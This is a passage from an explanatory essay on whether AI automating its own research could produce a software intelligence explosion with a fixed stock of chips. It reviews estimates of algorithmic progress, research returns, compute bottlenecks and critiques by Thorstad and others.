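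A ninefold correction would mean that compute requirements halved only about every six years, which is slower than even the small-scale experiments at MIT suggest. Whitfill's argument is more convincing as a reason for doubt than as a new estimate. In his simulations, true progress of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% or as 93%, depending on whether developers with better methods tended to use more data or less. His correction and scale dependence both explain the same gap between the 22,000-fold estimate and the experiments, so applying both in full would probably correct too much.

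A second study, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), examines what made the best models better. It covers 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 and uses their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It splits each model's performance into the effects of compute, progress shared by all developers, techniques particular to one developer, and whatever was left over.

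Mertens and colleagues estimate that scaling alone could account for the entire improvement at the frontier over the period they studied. Compute explained 77% of the performance of the best model in the first part of the period and 88% of the performance of the best model in the last part. The training compute of these top models grew nearly 5,000-fold. Progress shared by all developers was equivalent to 7.5 times as much compute, and almost all of it came by the middle of the period. Mertens and colleagues relied on outside estimates of compute for several large proprietary models, but when they left those models out, scaling was still the main cause. The study also excludes reasoning models, which improve partly by using more compute when they answer.

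### The software share of longer tasks

Another approach uses the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimated the effect of compute alone by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each 1% increase in training compute lengthened the time horizon by about 0.45%.

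Time horizons had grown much faster than this would predict from compute alone. The researchers attributed the rest to better algorithms, which implies a gain of about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2-fold to 37-fold. Tadepalli compared this with growth in training compute of 4.5-fold a year. On a log scale, where the two factors add, algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons, and the interval gives a range of 31% to 71%. Two other datasets give 40% and 52%.

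The 46% comes from a period when compute for experiments was also growing, so that share of the growth might not have continued without more compute. If it had, horizons would have doubled about every 285 days, rather than the roughly 131 days seen since 2023. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute for experiments drives algorithmic progress. In their model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of time horizons. Adding human researchers to the model lowers the reduction only slightly, to about 45%.

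Their assumption may be wrong, and they call it contestable. It also rules out a software-only acceleration from the start, so the model's results cannot count as evidence against one. The 46% shows that algorithms mattered a great deal for this measure while compute was growing, but not how much of their contribution depended on that growth.

### Discovering, training and benefiting

A method can need compute in three ways, and a freeze on new chips would affect each of them differently.

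Researchers may need compute to *discover* a method. In one calculation, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute, which leaves most of it for experiments. A scale-dependent method can look useless in a small test, as sparse attention did in the 50-million-weight model, so a team without large machines might discard it. The 2020 recipe for dividing compute was wrong partly because its creators had worked with small models.

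Yet discovering a method can also take little compute compared with using it later. The first transformers took about 3 × 10¹⁸ and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and the smaller figure is about one four-thousandth of the MIT group's compute budget for 2023. These figures exclude failed experiments during development. During a freeze, researchers could keep experimenting at the scales their existing chips allow, but they would have to guess how methods behave at larger scales.

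Developers also need compute to *train* a model with a new method. A transformer can't use an LSTM's weights, so switching from one to the other means training a new model from scratch, and the hardware available at the time must be able to do this at least once. More efficient methods make this easier by reducing the compute needed. But some methods require more than processing power. A mixture-of-experts model uses few of its weights for each token, yet the chips must still store all of them and exchange data quickly, so an old data centre might have enough processing power but too little memory. FlashAttention needs no new weights because it does the same calculation in a different order.

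The third need is for enough compute to *benefit* from a method once a developer has trained a model with it. Scale dependence matters here, and the MIT experiments measure this need best. If chip production stopped, developers would keep the gains that known methods give at the scale of their existing machines, including gains that only large machines can deliver. The transformer, for example, would remain just as useful. Developers would lose only the part of progress that came from moving to ever larger runs. The record supports neither the claim that a freeze on chip production would end algorithmic progress nor the claim that it would hardly matter, but someone who treats all three needs as one is likely to conclude one or the other.

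### Small models that match large old ones

Small models provide the best evidence that software can achieve a lot without more compute. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest model to score at least 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing. Google's Flan-UL2, the first in their data to reach that score, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored slightly higher with a fiftieth of the compute. Developer-specific techniques and shared progress contributed about equally to this reduction. If smaller developers are included, the reduction is nearly 8,000-fold.

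Larger models show a similar pattern, though the evidence is weaker. Sanderson and colleagues point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours to train its V3 model. Meta used about 31 million, on faster chips, to train a version of Llama 3.1 that performed about as well or worse. The two companies differed in several ways besides their methods, and some observers doubt DeepSeek's figure.

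These cases are evidence against the idea that better methods help only when compute grows, because the later models matched older ones with much less compute. A company with enough chips to train Flan-UL2 could have used them to train Minitron many times.

One weakness of the study is that it undercounts the compute behind distilled models. Mertens and colleagues calculate compute from a model's size and the amount of text in its training, which leaves out the compute used by its teacher. They nevertheless list "teacher models" among the techniques that make some developers more efficient. This omission does not matter if the teacher already exists when chip production stops, although distillation still cannot advance the best systems. The 15% threshold is also low, and models had passed it by January 2023.

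The small-model results don't necessarily contradict the estimate of only 20-fold progress in eleven years at small scale, because "small" refers to very different scales in the two studies. Minitron's training run used about 250,000 times as much compute as the 10¹⁶ FLOP behind the 20-fold figure. The MIT experiments also cover only methods up to 2023 and leave out improvements made after the main training run, which can be large. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the change from conventional to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Reasoning models take much more compute to run, so a developer with a fixed stock of chips would get part of that gain by running fewer copies.

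## Whether AI could speed up its own research on fixed chips

Human researchers made nearly all the recorded improvements in AI software, and AI companies hired many more of them each year. If chip production stopped, a company could still do more research by using AI systems as researchers. Any improvement these systems made to AI software would let the same chips do more research, which could lead to further improvements. A software intelligence explosion would depend on this feedback loop.

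Such loops often have little effect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of the Xerox 914, a photocopier released in 1959. It saved researchers trips to the library and presumably helped Xerox's staff develop the next photocopier, but the boost to photocopier development was tiny and faded almost at once. An explosion in AI would require each round of improvement to be enough to produce the next.

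### The argument step by step

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what would happen if the stock of chips stayed constant from the day an AI system could do every task in AI research, from choosing questions to testing the results. They define software as essentially everything except the raw hardware, including training data and scaffolding, so their definition is close to the fixed-chips reading.

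Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a developer that has just trained a model has enough chips to run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated that the chips needed to train a leading model in 2025 could then run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. They expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years.

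Counting copies could greatly overstate how much research they do. The first systems to match human experts might need thousands of seconds of reasoning to do what an expert does in one second, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expect this reasoning time to fall soon afterwards. They put the doubling time of software efficiency at about six months in 2025, and their rough guess is that full automation would cut it to a month or two.

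When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or better ones, which can then look for further improvements. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Tadepalli lists two that developers have already used up, which are removing duplicated passages from training text and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. Progress speeds up only if the research force grows faster than the amount of research each new doubling requires.

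### The arithmetic of r

Eth and Davidson imagine a set of chips that can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling then takes 50% longer than the one before, so progress slows.

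Suppose instead that the second doubling takes only three papers, and that each later one takes one and a half times as many papers as the last. The two researchers then finish it in a month and a half, and every later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last. An endless series of doublings would fit into eight months.

The *returns to software research*, or *r*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far. For efficiency to double once, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last. If the amount of research done each month is proportional to software efficiency, the monthly amount has meanwhile doubled. Dividing one by the other gives

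Time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

At *r* = 2 the ratio is about 0.71, so each doubling takes about 29% less time than the last. At *r* = 0.8 the ratio is about 1.19, so each doubling takes about 19% more time. At *r* = 1, every doubling takes the same time. In the example with papers, *r* is about 0.63 in the version that slows down and about 1.7 in the version that speeds up.

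The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes one month.

| *r* | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Time for five doublings (a 32-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 9.9 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 7.3 months |
| 1 | The same time | 5 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 4 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 2.8 months |
| 3 | 0.63 times as long | 2.4 months |

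Progress can be fast even as it slows down. At *r* = 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in ten months, which Eth and Davidson consider roughly comparable to a year of recent progress from software and hardware combined. That improvement would also start from systems already able to do all AI research. When *r* is above 1, the formula gives infinite efficiency within a finite time, which is impossible, so *r* must eventually fall.

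The formula also assumes that twice as many AI researchers do research twice as fast. In practice they would duplicate some of each other's work and would have to share a fixed amount of compute for experiments. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a paper by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden for the research organisation Forethought, allows for this by multiplying the exponent by a number *p*:

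Time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

Their central value for *p* is 0.3, so doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 23%. At *r* = 2, each doubling of software then takes 0.90 times as long as the last, compared with 0.71 times if *p* were 1. The low value of *p* makes the acceleration much gentler, but whether progress accelerates still depends only on whether *r* is above 1.

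### Estimates of r

Nobody can yet measure *r* for AI systems that do all the research, so estimates are based on research done by humans. If software efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, *r* is approximately the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Eth and Davidson apply this to algorithms in general. One survey found that the typical algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems. The numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which gives an *r* of about 4. They warn that this figure is especially rough, since the numbers of programmers and graduates are a poor measure of how many people worked on those algorithms.

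Most of the more careful estimates come from Epoch AI. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. The table also includes Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimate for language models, from *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025). Eth and Davidson report the other figures, and Tadepalli calculated the range for chess from its standard error.

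| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Linear programming, a method of planning under constraints | 1.1 | |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error | 1.6 | |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Programs that satisfy lists of logical conditions | 3.5 | |

Chess is the only field with a central estimate below 1, and at that value each doubling would take about 15% longer than the last. The estimate is also the most precise of the three that have ranges. Eth and Davidson give it less weight than the image recognition estimate because they think chess programs have less in common with leading AI systems. That is reasonable, but image recognition is also very different from automated research, and the low end of its range is below 1 too.

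All these estimates come from years when compute was growing, so dividing progress by the growth in researchers alone may make *r* too high. Eth and Davidson think each increase in scale may also have opened up new easy discoveries. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run and abilities that earlier systems lacked, which may make *r* too low. Eth and Davidson's best guess for *r* today is about 1 to 4, which they lower to about 0.5 to 2 for constant hardware.

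Forethought shows how much of such a guess is judgement. The calculation begins with the estimate for image recognition and changes it five times.

| Step | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate, from image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers make further gains after the main training run | About 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | About 3 |
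| Researchers get no new scales of hardware to explore | About 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before full automation arrives | About 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden's final figure is close to their starting one because large upward and downward corrections nearly cancel. The first correction doubles *r*, based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. If only this correction were removed, the result would be about 0.6. The correction for hardware scale uses the ratio between a halving time of 9 months for image recognition and the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found when they held performance fixed. The MIT experiments with older network designs suggest that the true correction could be larger. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both rapid acceleration and a marked slowdown.

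### How fast and how large an explosion might be

Even if progress accelerated, it might not go very far. To study this, Forethought simulates what would happen after a developer replaced each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times faster. That is 900 times as much research labour, but experiments would still take time and compute. Five researchers surveyed about such a workforce estimated that overall AI progress would be 2 to 20 times faster, averaging about 5. Davidson and Houlden assume that software progress alone would initially be 2 to 32 times faster, with a central value of 8.

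They ran the model many times with different values for the initial speed-up, *r*, *p* and the limits of software. About 60% of runs produced at least three years of AI progress within one year, and about 20% produced at least ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, with better chips and better software combined. They attribute half of that pace to software, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software progress, which they equate with about a thousandfold increase in effective compute.

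Training a leading model takes months, and if every improvement had to wait for a new training run, progress could not speed up much. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the training run. With a 30-fold gain, for example, they could train in a third of the time and still have ten times as much effective compute. Davidson and Houlden added this to their model by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of progress doubled. The chance of at least three years of progress in one year hardly changed, because by their rough estimate software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace doubles once. A sixth doubling to halve the training time therefore slows progress only a little.

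In another version of the model, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before full automation, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from about 17% to 32%. Davidson and Houlden also assumed higher returns and more room for improvement in this version, because it starts when software is less advanced, so the gradual start alone does not explain the increase. They call the whole model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they have little faith in the specific numbers. The simulations are more useful for showing that a few years of progress in one year requires much weaker assumptions than a few decades would.

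### Tadepalli's two conditions

Using a single *r* means treating research as one quantity, so that enough poor researchers can replace any good one. Tadepalli points out that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds this implausible, and the same objection applies to large numbers of mediocre AI systems.

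His own model divides AI research into many tasks. *Capability* is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is the amount of research that a unit of compute produces on the tasks AI can do. He uses the words unusually, counting an AI system's improvement at a task it could already do as efficiency. The tasks are complements, so too little work on one holds back the whole project. He sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.61, the value in Epoch AI's GATE model.

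Efficiency cannot produce an explosion by itself. Suppose AI can do half of the tasks and compute is so efficient that this half costs nothing. All the human researchers then work on the other half, which limits everything else. The most research the project can produce is

*L* / (1 − *α*)^(1/(1 − *σ*))

where *L* is the output of the researchers without AI, *α* is the share of tasks that AI can do and *σ* is the elasticity. With half the tasks automated, this is about six times *L*, however efficient the software becomes. Economists call this kind of drag from slowly improving tasks a Baumol effect.

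Capability is not enough by itself either. If AI learns to do more tasks but becomes no more efficient, the same compute is spread over more work. The total work done can never exceed the combined labour of the human and AI researchers, so the gains stop. In Tadepalli's model, efficiency improvements act like growth in the number of AI researchers.

An explosion therefore requires two kinds of returns to be greater than 1. *Efficiency returns* are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Tadepalli's central estimate is that efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and he estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year. Dividing the logarithms of these factors, 0.92 and 0.86, gives 1.07. This means each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed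 to keep progress from slowing.

*Capability returns* are harder to estimate because nobody has a list of all AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons as a substitute. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no longer ones. He counts only the 46% of the horizon's growth since 2023 that he attributes to software.

He also needs to know how research work is spread over tasks of different lengths. From METR's measurements of how long people took, he estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do until then. Putting these together gives

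Capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

where 1.31 describes how work is spread over task lengths, 0.46 is the software share, 1.93 is the yearly growth of time horizons on a log scale, 0.39 is 1 minus the elasticity and 0.86 is the growth of research staff. (The rounded inputs shown here give a slightly higher figure.)

The value of 1.31 is based on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, none longer than 18.5 hours. When Tadepalli includes all tasks over one hour, the value falls to 0.52, which would lower capability returns to about 1.4. METR also says its tasks differ from real work because they have a clear scope, automatic scoring and little outside context. If real research is harder to automate than these tasks, the capability estimate is too high.

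Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values for his inputs from ranges he chose to cover the published estimates. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Only capability improved fast enough in 37%, only efficiency did in 7%, and neither did in the remaining 7%. He does not consider the 49% to be the probability of an explosion. Different ranges would give a different share. He adds that even if the model were exactly right, data this noisy, from past rather than current AI development, could not support a precise probability.

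He is more confident that efficiency is the likely bottleneck, since its returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress matters more than all the other uncertainties combined. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

The four estimates behind Tadepalli's central figure for efficiency returns differ widely. The decline in inference prices implies returns of about 1.4, the estimate for language models from Ho and colleagues implies 1.15, and the one for image recognition implies 1.07. The fourth counts only the gains in the MIT experiments that did not depend on scale, and it implies about 0.1. That is very pessimistic for a company with a large fixed stock of chips, which would keep many of the scale-dependent gains. Still, the central figure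 is above 1 partly because Tadepalli gave the fourth estimate only a sixth of the weight. If research input included compute for experiments as well as staff, its growth rate would rise to about 1.15, and the central figure would fall to 0.8.

At Tadepalli's central estimate, a policy that lowered efficiency returns by only about 6% would prevent an explosion in the model, so the estimate is close to the threshold. He leaves out the compute needed for experiments and the possibility that AI becomes much better than people at choosing research directions. His model also always keeps some tasks that only humans can do. Eth and Davidson begin where those tasks end, so the capability condition does not arise for them. Tadepalli's analysis covers a stage of automation closer to the present.

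### What AI companies have measured

Developers have begun to measure how much of their research AI does, but according to Tadepalli they each report different statistics and have no agreed standard. One of the more detailed attempts is *Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development Inside Frontier Labs* by Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright (2026), written for the AI company Anthropic. They divided the company's model research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

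The increase is striking, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks and did not publish the rating for each task, so outsiders can't check them. In Tadepalli's formula, if AI had fully automated 26% of tasks, research output could rise to only about 2.2 times its level without AI, even with unlimited compute. Human supervision of those tasks would lower that limit, and AI help with the other 74% would raise it.

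Other measurements give higher figures because they cover less of the work. In *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), Favaro and Jack Clark report that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its systems in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. OpenAI said in *Research Acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose OpenAI's research priorities. If choosing priorities and judging results are hard to automate, they will limit the benefit of automated coding, as in Tadepalli's model.

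Most of these figures measure capability in his sense. None shows how quickly AI is becoming cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance, which he considers most important. They also don't show how much faster research went as a result, since a company can automate much of its coding while the pace of discovery barely changes.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Tom Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) also separates capability from efficiency. Tadepalli explains that the paper focuses on directly measuring how strongly research responds to each kind of improvement, whereas he calculates the responses from a theory of how research tasks fit together. Direct measurement requires fewer assumptions, but his method makes better use of the historical data. An earlier model by Cunningham and Manish Shetty treats AI research as picking apples, where AI can reach only up to a certain height.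 It assumes that AI labour is plentiful, so it cannot show whether efficiency would hold progress back.

### How much room software has left

All of these models need an upper limit on software progress, and the main evidence that this limit is high comes from the human brain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the computation in a human brain from birth to adulthood at about 10²⁴ FLOP and concludes that language models learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently. The 100,000 figure depends on the assumption that a future model, GPT-6 in the example, would take about 10²⁹ FLOP to train and would be as capable as a human. Forethought assumes 10²⁸ FLOP for the first system that can automate AI research, which makes the gap 10,000-fold. It allows a range from 100-fold to a million-fold.

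Davidson and Houlden argue that software could go well beyond the brain, partly because the brain learns from very little data for its size. It has about 10¹⁴ connections but processes only about a billion moments of experience in 30 years, while the usual recipe for language models calls for about 20 pieces of text per weight. If the same recipe applied to the brain, a model could match it with 10,000 to 100,000 times less training compute. People also spend only part of their lives learning things relevant to their work, and better teaching materials would help. The brain has physical limits too, since signals travel slowly through it and it cannot use the same weights in several places, as a transformer can.

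Davidson and Houlden add up their guesses for these and other possible gains and conclude that software could improve by a factor of between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ after AI research is automated. They call this a massive remaining uncertainty, and some of the gains may overlap. The estimate also goes far beyond the historical record. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell about a hundredfold in three years, and Davidson and Houlden found no example much larger than that over any period.

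The brain shows that a physical system can learn a great deal with 10²⁴ FLOP, but it is weaker evidence that a GPU can. Evolution shaped the brain's "software" and "hardware" together, whereas researchers with a fixed stock of chips could change only the software. Chips also have their own constraints, especially in moving data to and from memory, so an algorithm that suits the brain might run poorly on them.

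The limit affects how long progress would accelerate as well as where it would stop. In the Forethought model, *r* falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit. If *r* starts at 1.2 and the limit is a factor of 10¹¹ away, *r* falls to 1 once software has improved about 70-fold, which is a sixth of the distance on a log scale. Progress then slows down, although it can still be fast. If *r* starts at 3.6, progress accelerates for more than two-thirds of the distance. In reality, *r* might stay high until software is close to the limit or fall long before then.

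*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* concludes that there is a roughly even chance that an automated feedback loop would accelerate. It relies on the same Epoch AI research as the other estimates and on earlier work by Davidson, so it does not independently support them.

### Thorstad's case against an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad rejects the kind of growth that these arguments need. His *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) criticises the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He thinks such an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence, and that its defenders have offered very little.

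Thorstad's targets include Chalmers, who supported his claim of proportionate improvement by comparing Alan Turing with an average human. Chalmers argued that Turing was only slightly better at designing things, yet he designed a computer while the average human designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it doesn't show whether the same relationship would hold through many rounds of improvement. He also doubts that the difference between Turing and an average person was small.

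Thorstad also criticises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom modelled the rate of AI progress as the effort put into improving AI divided by the difficulty of improving it, and he gave reasons why the difficulty might stay low. In one version of his model, improvement gets easier as the system becomes more intelligent, so intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Bostrom cited Moore's Law as evidence for this version's assumption. Thorstad objects that the effort put into chips was not constant while they improved, and that a chip with more transistors is not proportionately more intelligent.

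Thorstad's main positive argument is that ideas get harder to find. US drug approvals per billion dollars of research fell from more than 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Semiconductor research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, so Moore's Law continued only because the industry spent far more on research. He argues that AIs doing research would face the same problem, because the difficulty lies in the subject and not in who studies it.

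This is a good reason to reject Bostrom's assumption, but it does not show that *r* is below 1. Falling productivity means that each doubling takes more research than the last, which is true at any finite value of *r*. Progress in a feedback loop slows only if each doubling takes more than twice as much research as the last. Moore's Law implies about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, so an 18-fold fall in productivity means that each one took about 14% more research than the last, far less than double. Eth and Davidson cite an earlier estimate by Davidson that *r* was about 7 for computing hardware and about 5 for GPUs, although both may be too high. Progress in chips, Thorstad's best example of diminishing returns, would therefore have accelerated if better chips had increased research effort in proportion. For drug research, *r* might well be below 1.

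Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a process speeds up without limit and the rest stays the same, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Tadepalli's capability condition expresses the same idea, allowing an explosion only if the remaining tenth keeps shrinking fast enough. Some of Thorstad's other obstacles, such as the cost of new semiconductor plants and the size of atoms, would slow an explosion that depended on better chips. They would affect a software-only explosion only by ruling out help from new hardware.

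He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the quantities people usually measure. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in compute has led at best to linear gains in performance. He challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. One possible answer is METR's time horizons, first published in 2025, which measure the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete and have doubled repeatedly. But compute grew exponentially over the same years, and task length may not be a measure of intelligence in the sense that Thorstad meant. The models in this section instead measure software by how much research it can do. This is easier to define, but Davidson and Houlden still had to guess how many extra copies an improvement in ability is worth.

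Thorstad's objection to Chalmers also applies to the estimates of *r*. They all describe a limited period in which humans did the research, and none shows that the same returns would continue after automation. The further progress has to go, the less reliable the estimates become. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only a short way beyond current knowledge. The simulated result, three years of progress in one, is far smaller than the growth he argues against, but it might still be enough to create dangerous abilities, particularly the ability to cause mass harm.

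## Whether scarce compute would stop the acceleration

Most estimates of *r*, the returns to software research, treat researchers as the only input. But AI researchers would also need chips to test their ideas. Tom Davidson sets out this objection and then tries to answer it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Nobody can work out by thought alone which AI methods will succeed. Careful planning gets more out of each chip, but beyond some point extra researchers only wait for machines. The easiest discoveries also come first, so each later one takes more experiments. Progress on a fixed stock of chips would therefore slow down, however many AI researchers a company could run.

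The AI researchers would also compete with the experiments for chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute running AI coding systems grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. The share must have started at 1% or less, but the increase suggests the company thought the AI labour was worth giving up some experiments for.

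### A formula for the limit

Economists can estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, written σ, from how companies respond to prices. If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, and companies respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. When σ is above 1, the inputs are *substitutes*, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, they are complements, like the research tasks in Tadepalli's model.

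A *constant-elasticity* production function assumes that σ stays the same whatever the mix of inputs. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

*Y* = [½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is compute for experiments and *L* is research labour. If all three start at 1, later values of *Y* show how many times faster progress has become.

The arithmetic is simplest at σ = 0.5, where ρ is −1 and the formula becomes *Y* = 2/(1/*K* + 1/*L*). If compute stays at 1, doubling labour gives 2/(1 + ½), or about 1.33, and ten times the labour gives about 1.82. As labour grows without limit, 1/*L* approaches 0 and *Y* approaches 2, so no number of AI researchers could make progress more than twice as fast.

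The table shows how much faster progress becomes as labour grows and compute stays fixed. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is below 1, the maximum speed-up is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), which is about 5 at σ = 0.7 and 512 at σ = 0.9. If σ is 1 or above, there is no maximum.

| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | A million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
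| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |

Small differences in the elasticity therefore determine whether a company with unlimited AI labour would work a few times faster or hundreds of times faster. But they hardly matter when labour grows only tenfold, so they are difficult to detect in existing data. Giving compute a weight of two-thirds instead of half would lower the maximum speed-up from 5 to about 2.6 at an elasticity of 0.7, and from 512 to about 38 at 0.9.

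These limits cap the speed of software progress, but a company working at top speed could still make large gains. At five times the recent pace, it would make five years of progress in one year. If software efficiency normally improves 2.5-fold to 3-fold a year, five years of progress would improve it roughly 100-fold to 240-fold. The real gain would be smaller, because ideas would get harder to find.

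### The case for a low elasticity

The figure of 0.7 comes from Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that a software-only "singularity" is unlikely. They accepted that it would be about as likely as not if researcher effort were the only input to research, but they thought that assumption was most likely wrong. In their view, research needs both thought and data, and much of the data comes from experiments, so once compute ran short, AI companies would have to do the physical work of getting more GPUs.

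Erdil and Barnett had no estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so they turned to other industries. A 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval put the elasticity between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7. Erdil and Barnett said that, at this value, a software-only singularity would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. They did not show the calculation, but Davidson guessed that they had reasoned from the maximum speed.

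Erdil and Barnett also pointed out that, among the kinds of software they had studied, AI had both the fastest growth in compute for experiments and the fastest progress, each growing about 3-fold to 4-fold a year. This is what one would expect if experiments drive progress, but investment in AI also paid for more researchers over the same years, so the match doesn't show which input mattered more. They acknowledged that it also doesn't show how far one input can replace the other.

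Their last piece of evidence is that decades of better programming tools have automated much of the work in research without an explosion of discoveries. This suggests that the tasks not yet automated limit the pace of research, but it is weak evidence about compute in particular. It also predates the AI systems that now write most of the code at some AI companies.

More recent evidence still shows no runaway acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point of AI capability on Epoch AI's combined benchmark index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported that the company's AI models made them four times as productive, after the models had gained 16 points. That is about 9% a point, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. But Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is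 growing, so they don't rule out that it will reach 15% in the near future.

Erdil and Barnett conceded that all their evidence was poor and that AI research might have an elasticity of 1 or more.

### What four companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research directly. They first worked out when software progress on fixed chips would become explosive. If σ is above 1, *r* must exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's share of research must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, a high *r* is not enough, and progress would explode only if each discovery made later ones so much easier that a human team of constant size could set off an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

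The middle case alone could prevent an explosion. Ho and Whitfill's estimates of *r* for three fields of AI were all above 1, but they also estimate that companies spend about two-thirds of their AI research money on compute. With an elasticity of 1, that cuts *r* to a third of its previous value. The central estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and the others also fall below 1. Davidson and Houlden's correction for fixed compute reduced *r* by only about a quarter.

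Whitfill and Wu's data contain 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took staff numbers from a business database and wages from company accounts, filling the gaps with job advertisements and salary websites. They used the cost of renting GPUs as the price of compute.

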